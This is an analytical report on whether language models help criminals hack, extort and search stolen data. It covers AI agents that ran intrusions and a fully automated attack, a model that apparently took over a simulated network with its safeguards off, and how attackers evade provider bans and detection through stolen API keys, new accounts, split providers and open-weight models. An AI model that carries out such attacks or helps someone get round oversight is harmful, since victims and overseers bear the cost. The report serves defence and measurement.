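None of the published accounts gives the operator's level of skill. ITPro describes a coding chatbot, "a simple prompt" and a set of instructions for the agents, which a beginner could have used. But the operator had broken into the cloud systems before the agents started, which the six hours don't include, and somebody had prepared the agents' instructions in advance. Both details suggest some experience.

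The operator's skill is unknown because sources disagree about who carried out the attack. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, a criminal group that has repeatedly planted malicious code in software that developers download and that uses its own credential-stealing programs. TeamPCP's involvement would show that the operator was skilled, but SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) both treat the group as a separate actor. The case should therefore not count as a beginner's success.

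John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, told The Hacker News that "all threat actors" can now be assumed to use AI in some way and to have benefited from it. That does not show whether beginners benefit most.

### Attacks that run by themselves

When Google published the September report, it had not yet seen criminals use a fully automatic system against real targets, but two months later it had. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that found flaws in widely used software, wrote attacks and carried them out with no person involved at any stage. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

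Google's analysts now expect more attackers to use such systems, partly because of the "low barrier to entry". This is closer to Amazon's view than their February report was, which emphasised how much faster existing attackers could work.

Someone who receives a finished system may need little skill to use it, but somebody still has to build it. In the French case, one file included a note on where to enter the access keys for the models. The builder may have expected other people to run the system, although programmers also leave such notes for themselves. Ransomware affiliates already rely on software that others wrote, and they would have much less to learn if a system also chose which flaw to exploit and wrote the attack.

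Attack software that is easy to produce also creates a problem for anyone who can't judge its quality. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Within days, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited the flaws appeared, but Otto reports that most did not work and that models had probably written them. An expert can often see from the code that such a program is useless, but a beginner has to try one after another, or rely on an agent to do so, and each failed attempt may alert the target.

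### Tests with and without a model

None of these attacks has a comparison group, and controlled studies of hacking, which would provide one, are scarce. Meta ran one for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on a family of open-weight models. It recruited 62 of its own employees, half of whom had hacking experience. They tried one hacking challenge with internet access, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced group did significantly better with the model.

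The study rightly measures uplift against ordinary internet access, but 31 beginners are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. All participants used the model in the second round, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. Meta was releasing the model for anyone to download, so it had an interest in finding no uplift. Above all, the study is out of date, because models have improved greatly since 2024.

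In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was well protected, and the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

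The test conditions were in some respects easier than those a criminal would face. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company may have staff watching for intruders, and Google found that automated attack tools leave obvious traces.

Even so, a beginner who could use a model this capable without its safeguards would need much less knowledge of hacking. Amazon's attacker gave up on well-protected networks in February because neither the attacker nor the models could find a way through. Ten months later, a model could get through a simulated one with nobody advising it.

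Epoch AI found that small open models trail the best models by a year or less. If that also holds for hacking, anyone, including criminals, could download a model with this ability by about the end of 2027.

### Breaking in and reading are different skills

A beginner can also skip the break-in by buying unanalysed data or downloading files that a ransomware group has published. They then only have to find something valuable in the data.

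With a language model, searching stolen data should be easier to learn than hacking. A thief can ask in ordinary language which documents mention a lawsuit, and doesn't have to deal with defenders who change passwords or call a security team in response. The request also looks like office work, so a model is less likely to refuse it than a request for help with hacking, as the Mexican case suggested. Simple searches don't require the newest models, since an inexpensive one from 2024 found passwords well in the Enron emails.

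In the profiling study of December 2026, agents matched professional investigators, which is some evidence that models can replace expertise in this kind of work. But experienced researchers built the agents, which worked from public information about people who had agreed to take part. No published study appears to have given beginners a stolen archive and compared their results with and without a model.

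The known attacks do not fill this gap. The ransomware seller wrote software, and the teenagers tried passwords. The attacker Amazon described gave a model a full description of one victim's network, including working logins, and asked for a plan. That involved reading, but the purpose was to get further into the network. FulcrumSec and the operator who attacked at least 17 organisations came closer to searching files for valuable secrets, but neither looks like a beginner.

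Beginners are also the least able to catch a model's false findings, which are harder to notice than a failed login. If a model misread a contract, a lawyer or an accountant might see the mistake, but a teenager would probably miss it and send a threat based on it.

After finding the right document, the thief must still contact the victim, prove that the threat is real and collect the money without being caught. Models can already help with the letters and the bargaining, as in the Israeli case. But Aurora's payments passed through a laundering network used in several attacks, and a beginner working alone would have to find and trust other criminals to get the same service.

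## Whether the effect shows in the totals

If models make attackers much more capable, the effect should eventually appear in overall crime figures. Attackers who work faster should reach more victims, and smaller victims should become worth extorting when reading their files takes less work. Demands based on the stolen files should persuade more victims to pay, or to pay more. If beginners gain the most, there should also be more first-time offenders.

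Most of the available figures cover ransomware and data extortion. Someone blackmailed over an old email never appears on a gang's website, so models could already have a large effect on that kind of crime without changing these totals.

### 289 reported attacks

The most direct count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it in a few weeks from published reports. It held 289 cases on 17 November 2026.

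| Year | Reported attacks | AI ran all or part of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Each case has a grade for the strength of the evidence that the attacker used AI. In the 146 "confirmed" cases, a model provider, victim, government or main investigator has said that the attacker used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts. The 110 "strong" cases rest on a credible security firm's inference, for example from the style of the code. The other 33 cases are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim.

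A confirmed case is therefore one in which the attacker used AI, whether or not it helped. For example, the ransomware seller in Anthropic's August 2025 report counts as confirmed, though nobody has shown how much harm the seller's product did. The grade also doesn't require a second independent source. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 are known only through another incident database.

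The cases also cover much more than language models. All five from 2023 involve faked faces or voices, as do at least ten of the 27 from 2024.

The number of reports more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the number of attacks may not have. Model providers now publish regular accounts of misuse, and investigators know what traces to look for. One announcement can also add several cases at once. All five entries for February 2024 describe hacking groups that used ChatGPT, and they seem to come from one disclosure rather than five separate attacks in the same month.

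The share of cases in which AI ran at least part of the attack is more informative than the total, because more reporting of the same mix of attacks would not change it. That share rose from none in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. Publishers have probably become more selective, since an attacker who only asks a chatbot to polish an email is no longer news, and this could explain part of the rise. But models also became far better at hacking over the same period, so some of the increase is surely real.

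Miessler (2026) acknowledges that *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* misses some cases and gets others wrong. A second site by Miessler lists 154 freely available tools that let AI agents carry out attacks. Only 14 of them have turned up in reported attacks. Attackers may be ignoring the rest, or investigators may seldom find out which tool an attacker used.

Totals from other collections aren't comparable. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has 7,725 entries, about 27 times as many, because it includes researchers' experiments and attacks on AI systems themselves.

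### CrowdStrike's 89%

In February 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced in the headline of the press release for its annual report that "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". On its page promoting the report, the company describes the same figure as a rise in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". The figure may therefore count all attacks by any group that has used AI for something, including attacks in which the group didn't use it.

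Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year. In the first year, investigators know that four of the groups use AI, and in the second year they know that eight do. The recorded number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries doubles from 40 to 80, even though the groups carried out 100 attacks in both years.

CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks and published the figure on its investor website, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the more alarming wording. The details are less alarming, since attackers used AI to improve existing methods rather than invent new ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*.

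The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then added the headline to its monitor of harm from AI. The entry, *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes*, records CrowdStrike's annual report as an "AI Incident" in its own right, with an explanation written by an AI. Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries will therefore count the report as an attack.

Connolly (2026), writing from within the industry, is also sceptical. In *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, Connolly sees "a degree of self-promotion and marketing" behind headlines about AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Connolly's employer, Emsisoft, sells antivirus software and could easily have played up the danger.

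### More names on leak sites

Several companies count the victims that ransomware groups name on their leak sites. KELA found 3,349 claimed victims between 1 January and 13 May 2026, about 424 (14.5%) more than in the same period of 2025. The Gentlemen, a group that was not yet active in early 2025, claimed 328 of them. Without its victims the rise would have been about 3%, but if the group had not existed, some of its affiliates would presumably have worked for another.

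Check Point's counts show a much steeper rise later in the year. The 2025 figure comes from a repost in OffSeq's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), and the latest comes from Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

| Quarter | Victims listed | Active groups | Share of the ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 57% |
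| January to March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| April to June 2026 | 2,139 | 91 to 93 | over half |
| July to September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

The latest total is a record and 78% higher than a year earlier. All of the growth since the start of 2026 came from outside the ten largest groups. Their share works out at about 1,510 victims in the first quarter and 1,390 in the third, while the total for all other groups rose from about 610 to 1,440. This is roughly what you would expect if models were helping small and new groups most.

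Existing criminals changing names could also explain this. Of the 117 groups, 42 had never claimed a victim before, but a new name may belong to an experienced affiliate. Researchers think that LockBit's former affiliates joined rival groups after police disrupted it in 2024, and mostly stayed there. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) says this is common: police action scatters affiliates, and the surviving groups absorb them. The same report concluded that ransomware had "decisively reversed course" towards a few large groups. Two quarters later the ten largest had less than half of the victims, so a single quarter is a poor guide to longer trends.

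Trackers disagree about the totals as well. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks for the third quarter, a figure from the research site Comparitech. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 victims in the first half of the year, 47% more than Check Point's count. It puts the annual rise at 32%, but Flashpoint gives 45% elsewhere. A tracker that always counts in the same way can still detect a trend, but comparing one company's 2025 total with another's 2026 total could give almost any result, depending on which companies are chosen.

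The number of listed victims can rise without more attacks. DeadLock, one of the groups in Check Point's count, published most of its victims in a single batch in July, and these were apparently older cases. Leak sites also mainly name victims who refuse to pay, so the lists get longer when fewer victims pay. Among Coveware's cases, the share who paid fell from 26% in the second quarter of 2025 to 19% a year later, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). If leak sites listed every victim who refused and none who paid, this drop would add about 9% to the lists with the same number of attacks.

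In 2025, claimed attacks rose by about half, but Apostol reports in *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* that the share of organisations affected by ransomware fell in every region.

Some of the increases have specific causes unrelated to language models. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) traces a record number of attacks by the group Akira in July and August 2025 to one software flaw. The Gentlemen began with a stockpile of about 14,700 firewalls that someone had already broken into, according to a summary of Check Point's research in daily.dev's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). KELA found that the group's members had also studied the leaked internal chats of Black Basta, an earlier ransomware group, as a practical guide. A model may have helped The Gentlemen too, but the firewalls and the chats would have helped a lot by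 themselves.

### What victims pay

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* adds that only 28% of victims paid, the lowest share so far. The total was 8% below the $892 million for 2024. But Chainalysis first put 2024 at $813 million and raised the figure as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 total to grow to about $900 million in the same way, which would be just under 1% more than in 2024.

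Attackers claimed about 50% more victims but collected roughly the same amount of money, so income per claimed victim fell by a third or more. If language models made attackers more productive in 2025, they helped them make more attempts without raising total revenue.

The median ransom payment, however, rose from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Chainalysis data reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Better-informed demands could explain the increase, but the median would also rise if the victims who made the smallest payments stopped paying and everyone else paid the same amount as before.

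Coveware's cases provide more recent figures and separate the victims who suffered only data theft.

| Quarter | Median payment | Share who paid, all cases | Share who paid, data theft only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $325,000 | 20% | 25% |
| April to June 2026 | $150,000 | 19% | 15% |
| July to September 2026 | $400,000 | slightly higher | slightly higher |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to the use of models on stolen files. A victim of pure data theft has nothing to recover, so the attacker can bargain only with the contents of the files. If reading those files well made threats much more effective, the share in this column should have risen. It fell to a record low while several groups were using models or talking about using them.

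Models could still be giving attackers a modest benefit, because the share of victims who pay might have fallen even further without them. The samples are also small. The percentages for industry and company size in Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) all fit a total of 99 cases. If the payment rate comes from about as many, the 19% has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, and the rate for theft alone is even less certain. Coveware's parent company, Veeam, sells backup software and gains when companies conclude that paying is pointless, but figures from elsewhere are similar. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, reports that under 21% of victims paid in GuidePoint Security's negotiations in the third quarter of 2026.

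A few attackers did earn a great deal from sensitive files. The Silent Ransom Group threatened to expose law firms' confidential records, and the large payments it received helped push the average payment recorded by Coveware to $1.88 million in the second quarter. The group got in by phoning staff and even by walking into offices posing as IT support. Its success shows that the right files can be worth millions, but it hardly needed a language model to find them, because almost everything on a senior partner's laptop is confidential.

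Figures on demands are scarcer. Arete (2026), which also handles cases for victims, found that the median demand was lower in the first quarter than in 2025, while the median payment was higher. An attacker who knew more about each victim might ask for less and collect a larger share of it. But a change in which companies were attacked could produce the same pattern. No public data series records how often demands quote the stolen files.

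### Smaller victims and newer criminals

So far, Coveware's client data don't support the prediction that victims would get smaller. Its clients' median size rose by half in the second quarter of 2026, to 750 employees, and the share of cases involving companies with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14% to 19%. But Coveware would probably miss much of a shift towards small victims, since few tiny firms hire a specialist negotiator. Chainalysis's median payment for 2025 was less than a fifth of Coveware's for the end of that year, so many of the victims who pay must not be Coveware clients.

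Evidence of first-time offenders is no firmer. Coveware calls attackers who work alone or in very small teams "lone wolves". They accounted for 13% of cases in the first quarter of 2026 and 17% in the second, and Veeam announced that such attacks "continue to rise". Their share fell to 6% in the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Lone attackers also aren't necessarily beginners, because an affiliate who leaves a large group can work alone too.

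Pogorelec reports that Spanish and German authorities, with Europol, dismantled the ransomware group KillSec and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. As with the three boys in the Rakuten Mobile fraud, we can infer little from age alone about how much language models helped.

### A comparison that could isolate the models

Counting more victims or reports won't show whether language models help attackers, because new groups, police action and victims' growing refusal to pay also affect those counts. A better test would track what attackers earn per victim before and after they start using a model to read stolen files, and compare the change with that of attackers who don't use one over the same months. A general fall in payments would affect both sets of attackers, so a difference between them would be much stronger evidence that the model had an effect.

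It is hard to tell when a group started using a model, because investigators usually learn this only from leaked chats or exposed servers. The groups that adopt models first may also be the ones that were already improving. A provider's ban gives a cleaner test, since the attacker loses the model on a known day, however well business is going. If the attacker's income then drops while that of similar groups doesn't, the model was probably contributing. Income might also hold steady because the attacker moved to another model, so investigators would need to check for that.

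Negotiators could run a simpler test with records they already hold, by comparing theft-only cases where the demand used details from the files with those where it didn't. This would measure how much reading the files helps attackers, whether a person or a model does the reading. They would need about 250 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the payment rate from 15% to 25%. Coveware handles around a hundred cases a quarter, not all of them theft-only, so it would need well over a year to collect that many, and several firms would have to pool their records.

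## What model providers and data holders can do

A model provider can cut off an attacker who uses its service, but this works only as long as the attacker depends on the provider's servers. An organisation that holds data can delete files so that a thief has less to find. A thief can't use any model to search a file that was deleted before the break-in, but organisations need many of their files and must keep some by law.

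### How providers find attackers

Anthropic gets leads from automated detection tools, its enforcement staff, partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then review what the user was doing, try to identify who is responsible and ban the accounts. Google combats misuse of its Gemini models with account bans, protections built into the models, and classifiers, which are programs that separate likely abuse from ordinary use.

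Model providers can use what they learn from one case to detect later ones. After banning GTG-2002, an extortionist who attacked at least 17 organisations, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that kind of operation and a second detection method. It also shared technical indicators with partners. Anthropic's announcement came too early to show whether any of these measures worked.

The number of banned accounts doesn't show how common attackers are. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but these are only the ones it had enough detail to assess. Even a full count would leave out everyone the company missed. If bans doubled next year, the cause could be more attackers or better detection.

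### Bans usually come after the theft

Published cases give some idea of how long attackers can use a model before they lose access. Two involve stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model and identify which customer to bill.

| Attacker | Published time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group GTG-1002 | up to two weeks | delay before Anthropic detected it |
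| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | about three weeks | attacks using one victim's key |
| A French-speaking political hacker | one month | a campaign run entirely on stolen keys |
| The attacker in Mexico | about seven weeks | attacks on government bodies |
| GTG-2002 | more than three months | the whole operation |

Only the first figure measures a detection delay. The others may include days when the provider had nothing suspicious to notice. In Mexico, though, neither provider claimed to have noticed the attacker first.

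Even two weeks is long compared with the time a theft takes. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a breach of a software company that took only hours from first access to bulk theft, and another breach in which the attacker went from one stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban rarely comes in time to protect the first victim, but it can protect later ones. If GTG-2002 attacked 17 organisations in a month at a steady pace, catching the operator a week earlier would have spared about four of them.

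Banned attackers can also come back. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that some register new accounts automatically and move from one to the next. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. The provider has to separate the thief's requests from the customer's, and cancelling the key interrupts the customer's work too.

Providers can catch some returning attackers by sharing what they know. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed on Claude. Anthropic's account allowed OpenAI to link the operation to people OpenAI had acted against the year before. These people had kept operating after losing access to one provider's model.

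Providers have more need to share information when an attacker splits the work between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several models. In Mexico, the attacker used Claude to run commands on the victims' machines and GPT-4.1 to summarise the results, so each company could see only part of the attack.

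Sharing threat indicators can expose an intruder in a company's network, but it does nothing against someone who later buys the stolen files and reads them on their own computer.

### A thief's request can look like an auditor's

An auditor, a journalist, a thief or a team responding to a breach might give a model a folder of contracts and ask which ones mention a lawsuit and who signed them. The provider can't tell from the files whether the user is a thief, because journalists and breach-response teams also work with stolen documents. It can't rely on the user's explanation either, since a thief can claim to be an auditor.

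Many of the requests in providers' own cases resemble those of ordinary users. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers mostly use models as other people do, for research and solving technical problems. Some asked for the organisational structure of a large company's finance, security or personnel department, which a recruiter or salesperson might also want. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove links and prepare data for spreadsheets.

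Refusing all requests of this kind would hurt many honest users, including potential victims. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to carry them out. A filter that blocked every message resembling a scam would mostly block people who were checking whether they were being cheated.

A detector can be accurate and still flag mainly innocent people. Suppose a million accounts analyse large sets of documents, and 100 of those accounts belong to thieves. A detector that catches 90% of the thieves and flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 90 thieves and about 1,000 honest customers. Banning everyone it flags would shut out about eleven honest customers for each thief. People could review all 1,090 accounts first, but this takes time, and the reviewers would have to judge the same ambiguous requests as the detector.

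Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking deanonymisation because their method for matching accounts consists of summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless. They think better refusals might help somewhat. Their test of an agent on Anthropic's interviews can't show how much, because they counted refusals together with attempts in which the agent simply declined to name anyone.

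A provider can identify attackers whose individual requests look ordinary by also examining related accounts and evidence from outside its service. Four months before the deanonymisation study appeared, OpenAI wrote that it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". It identified a cluster of Korean-language accounts even though each seemed to have its own narrow purpose, such as converting browser extensions or configuring servers. In another case, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

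But those attackers also wanted help with malware or phishing, which gave investigators more evidence. Someone who only matches accounts or searches a purchased archive may never make an obviously criminal request. The volume of requests might stand out, since few people need profiles of thousands of strangers, but recruiters and market researchers sometimes do. The reply is therefore convincing when attackers run a whole operation through one provider, but much weaker when they use the model only to read data.

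Looking for patterns also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to keep records of what they do and sometimes let staff examine those records. The customers include law firms and hospitals with confidential documents.

### Models that nobody monitors

A provider can watch for misuse of a hosted model because every request passes through its computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the files and answers stay there, so the model's maker has no records to search and no account to close. The maker also can't add better safeguards later to copies that people already have.

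An attacker who rents a machine to run a model, as a member of The Gentlemen proposed, still relies on a hosting company. That company may have payment details and can end the rental, but it normally has no reason to know what data the model is processing.

Security Affairs' *Google*, a press account of Google's February 2026 findings, reports that most attackers rely on established services such as Gemini because they can't build their own models. Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a private AI for criminals, ran on both commercial and open-source tools. This suggests that hosted services still matter to criminals. However, an attacker can use an open-weight model without building one, and Google sees much more of the activity on its own service than on private machines.

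Providers have more control over the use of models for hacking than over their use for searching stolen data and identifying people. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly limit help with harmful hacking tasks. It may have missed some, but an attacker who needs the best model for a difficult intrusion has to get past such safeguards. Searching data and identifying people are less demanding tasks. Inexpensive models did well in the Enron password search, and open-weight models were among the best at identifying people in artificial interviews. Bans can still slow and inconvenience a thief, but they can't prevent thieves from using models for these tasks.

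### Keeping less and publishing less

Data holders can reduce what thieves are able to steal by deleting data, because a thief can't copy a file that no longer exists. Deletion matters more now that language models can search old archives cheaply. A company might once have assumed that nobody would go through ten years of its email, but a model can do so for what a few hours of a person's work would cost.

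How much deleting files helps depends on which ones the company deletes. An extortionist may need only a dozen damaging documents, so deleting half the archive at random could leave the threat almost unchanged. Copies of identity documents, old medical notes and closed personnel cases are better places to start than the oldest files. This advice is based on reasoning about what thieves look for, rather than on comparing companies that deleted different amounts of data.

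In the deanonymisation test on film opinions, users who had mentioned many of the same films in both places were much easier to trace than those with one film in common. Deleting old posts should therefore make a person harder to trace, but the test compared talkative users with quiet ones, so it didn't measure the effect of deletion. Deletion also can't remove copies that others have already made.

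Data holders also have to delete the data they no longer need from their suppliers' systems. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Even if a customer had cleared its own servers, the attacker could still have taken everything it had left with that provider.

Stolen records can remain dangerous for years because criminals combine them. The French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report used Claude to build a search engine containing tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches and the hacker's own thefts. The rows included national health identifiers and information from breaches of the justice system. Visitors to a site on the dark web could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Deleting a record after a theft doesn't remove it from such a collection, so organisations have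 to delete unneeded data beforehand.

Websites that host public posts can slow down collection. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly software can request user data, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports, but they did not test these measures. The limits should hinder someone comparing 89,000 accounts much more than a stalker interested in one account, who may need to read no more than an ordinary visitor does. They would also hinder researchers and archivists.

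Before releasing interviews or other text, a data holder can check whether an agent can identify the people in it, as Lermen and colleagues also propose. They warn that older privacy methods, designed for tables with fixed columns, don't account for clues scattered through prose. Removing names is often not enough, as Anthropic's redacted interviews showed.

More thorough changes to the text may work better. Lermen and colleagues cite research by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models tested struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. In Wen and Li's test, replacing some true details with false ones more than halved the success rate. Both approaches make the text less useful to honest readers, and false details could mislead them. For some data, the only reliable protection is not to publish it.

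### Encryption and stolen passwords

Encrypted files are useless to a thief who takes a laptop or copies a disk without the key. Encryption protects much less against an intruder who logs in as an employee, because the system then decrypts the files as usual. It also fails if the key is stored with the data, as may have happened in some of the leaks where Lab 1 found cryptographic keys. Encryption is most useful for archives that few people need to open and whose key is kept somewhere else.

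Changing an exposed password on every site where the owner used it makes the stolen copy useless. Verizon's figures on leaks in the months before ransomware attacks suggest there is often time to do this. But Verizon didn't test whether changing the passwords would have prevented those attacks.

Changing passwords is not enough if the attacker has another way in. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access after the victims replaced the old ones. In a separate case, malicious software kept collecting new logins from an infected computer after a reset. Besides changing passwords, the victim therefore needs to clean the computer, end all open sessions and remove any accounts or keys it doesn't recognise. The same applies to API keys for AI models, which attackers can use to run their next attack at the victim's expense.

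Companies can also look for exposed secrets before a thief does. For example, a company could run the Enron password search on its own email, change any passwords it finds and delete the messages containing them. This advice has better support than most because Carlini and colleagues measured how well the search works, but they didn't measure how much harm this would prevent.

### What backups can't do

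Backups let a victim recover files that an attacker has encrypted. Carlini and colleagues note that many people now keep their files in the cloud, which similarly weakens the attacker's position. This is one reason many ransomware groups now also threaten to publish stolen files.

Backups don't protect against the threat to publish stolen data, because the attacker still has a copy. Paying doesn't reliably remove the threat either, and in Coveware's cases, most victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted refuse to pay. A company can survive that decision quite well, but the customers and employees named in the files have no say in it.

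A company needs at least one backup that an intruder in its main network can't change. Anthropic reports that the French-speaking hacker tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have reinfected the victim's systems. Old backups may also contain files that a company has deleted everywhere else, so a policy of keeping less data has to cover backups too.

### Reading a leak in order to warn people

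After thieves take the files, the data holder can still warn the people whose information is in them. Someone who knows that a bank statement has leaked can watch for fraud, and someone whose medical history has leaked can at least prepare for a blackmail attempt. These warnings help most when they come early, which is why the year-long review at Synnovis was so harmful to patients.

Language models should be able to shorten this work. They can list the people mentioned in each document, recognise the kind of information it contains and group records that seem to concern the same person. If each file were the length of an email, reading 109,000 of them, the average number in Lab 1's study, would cost about $13 to $22 at the rate of the Enron password search. Scans and long reports would cost more, but still much less than a team of specialists.

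Checking the model's results would cost a breach-response team far more than having the model read the files, because the team has to find everyone affected. If a leak names 100,000 people and the model finds 95% of them, 5,000 receive no warning. The team also has to avoid sending one patient's details to another with the same name. An extortionist looking for a dozen damaging documents could miss far more than 5% and still succeed, so the same model may save a thief more work than it saves the breached organization.

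Sending warnings in stages could reduce the harm from this difference. The breached organization could first contact people whose bank details, passwords or medical records the model has clearly identified, then have specialists work through the uncertain cases. This suggestion would need a trial on a real leak to measure how much sooner people learned of the danger and how many warnings were wrong.

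A hospital that does not want to send leaked patient records to another company for analysis can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Such models appeal to thieves for the same reason, since no outside company receives the files.
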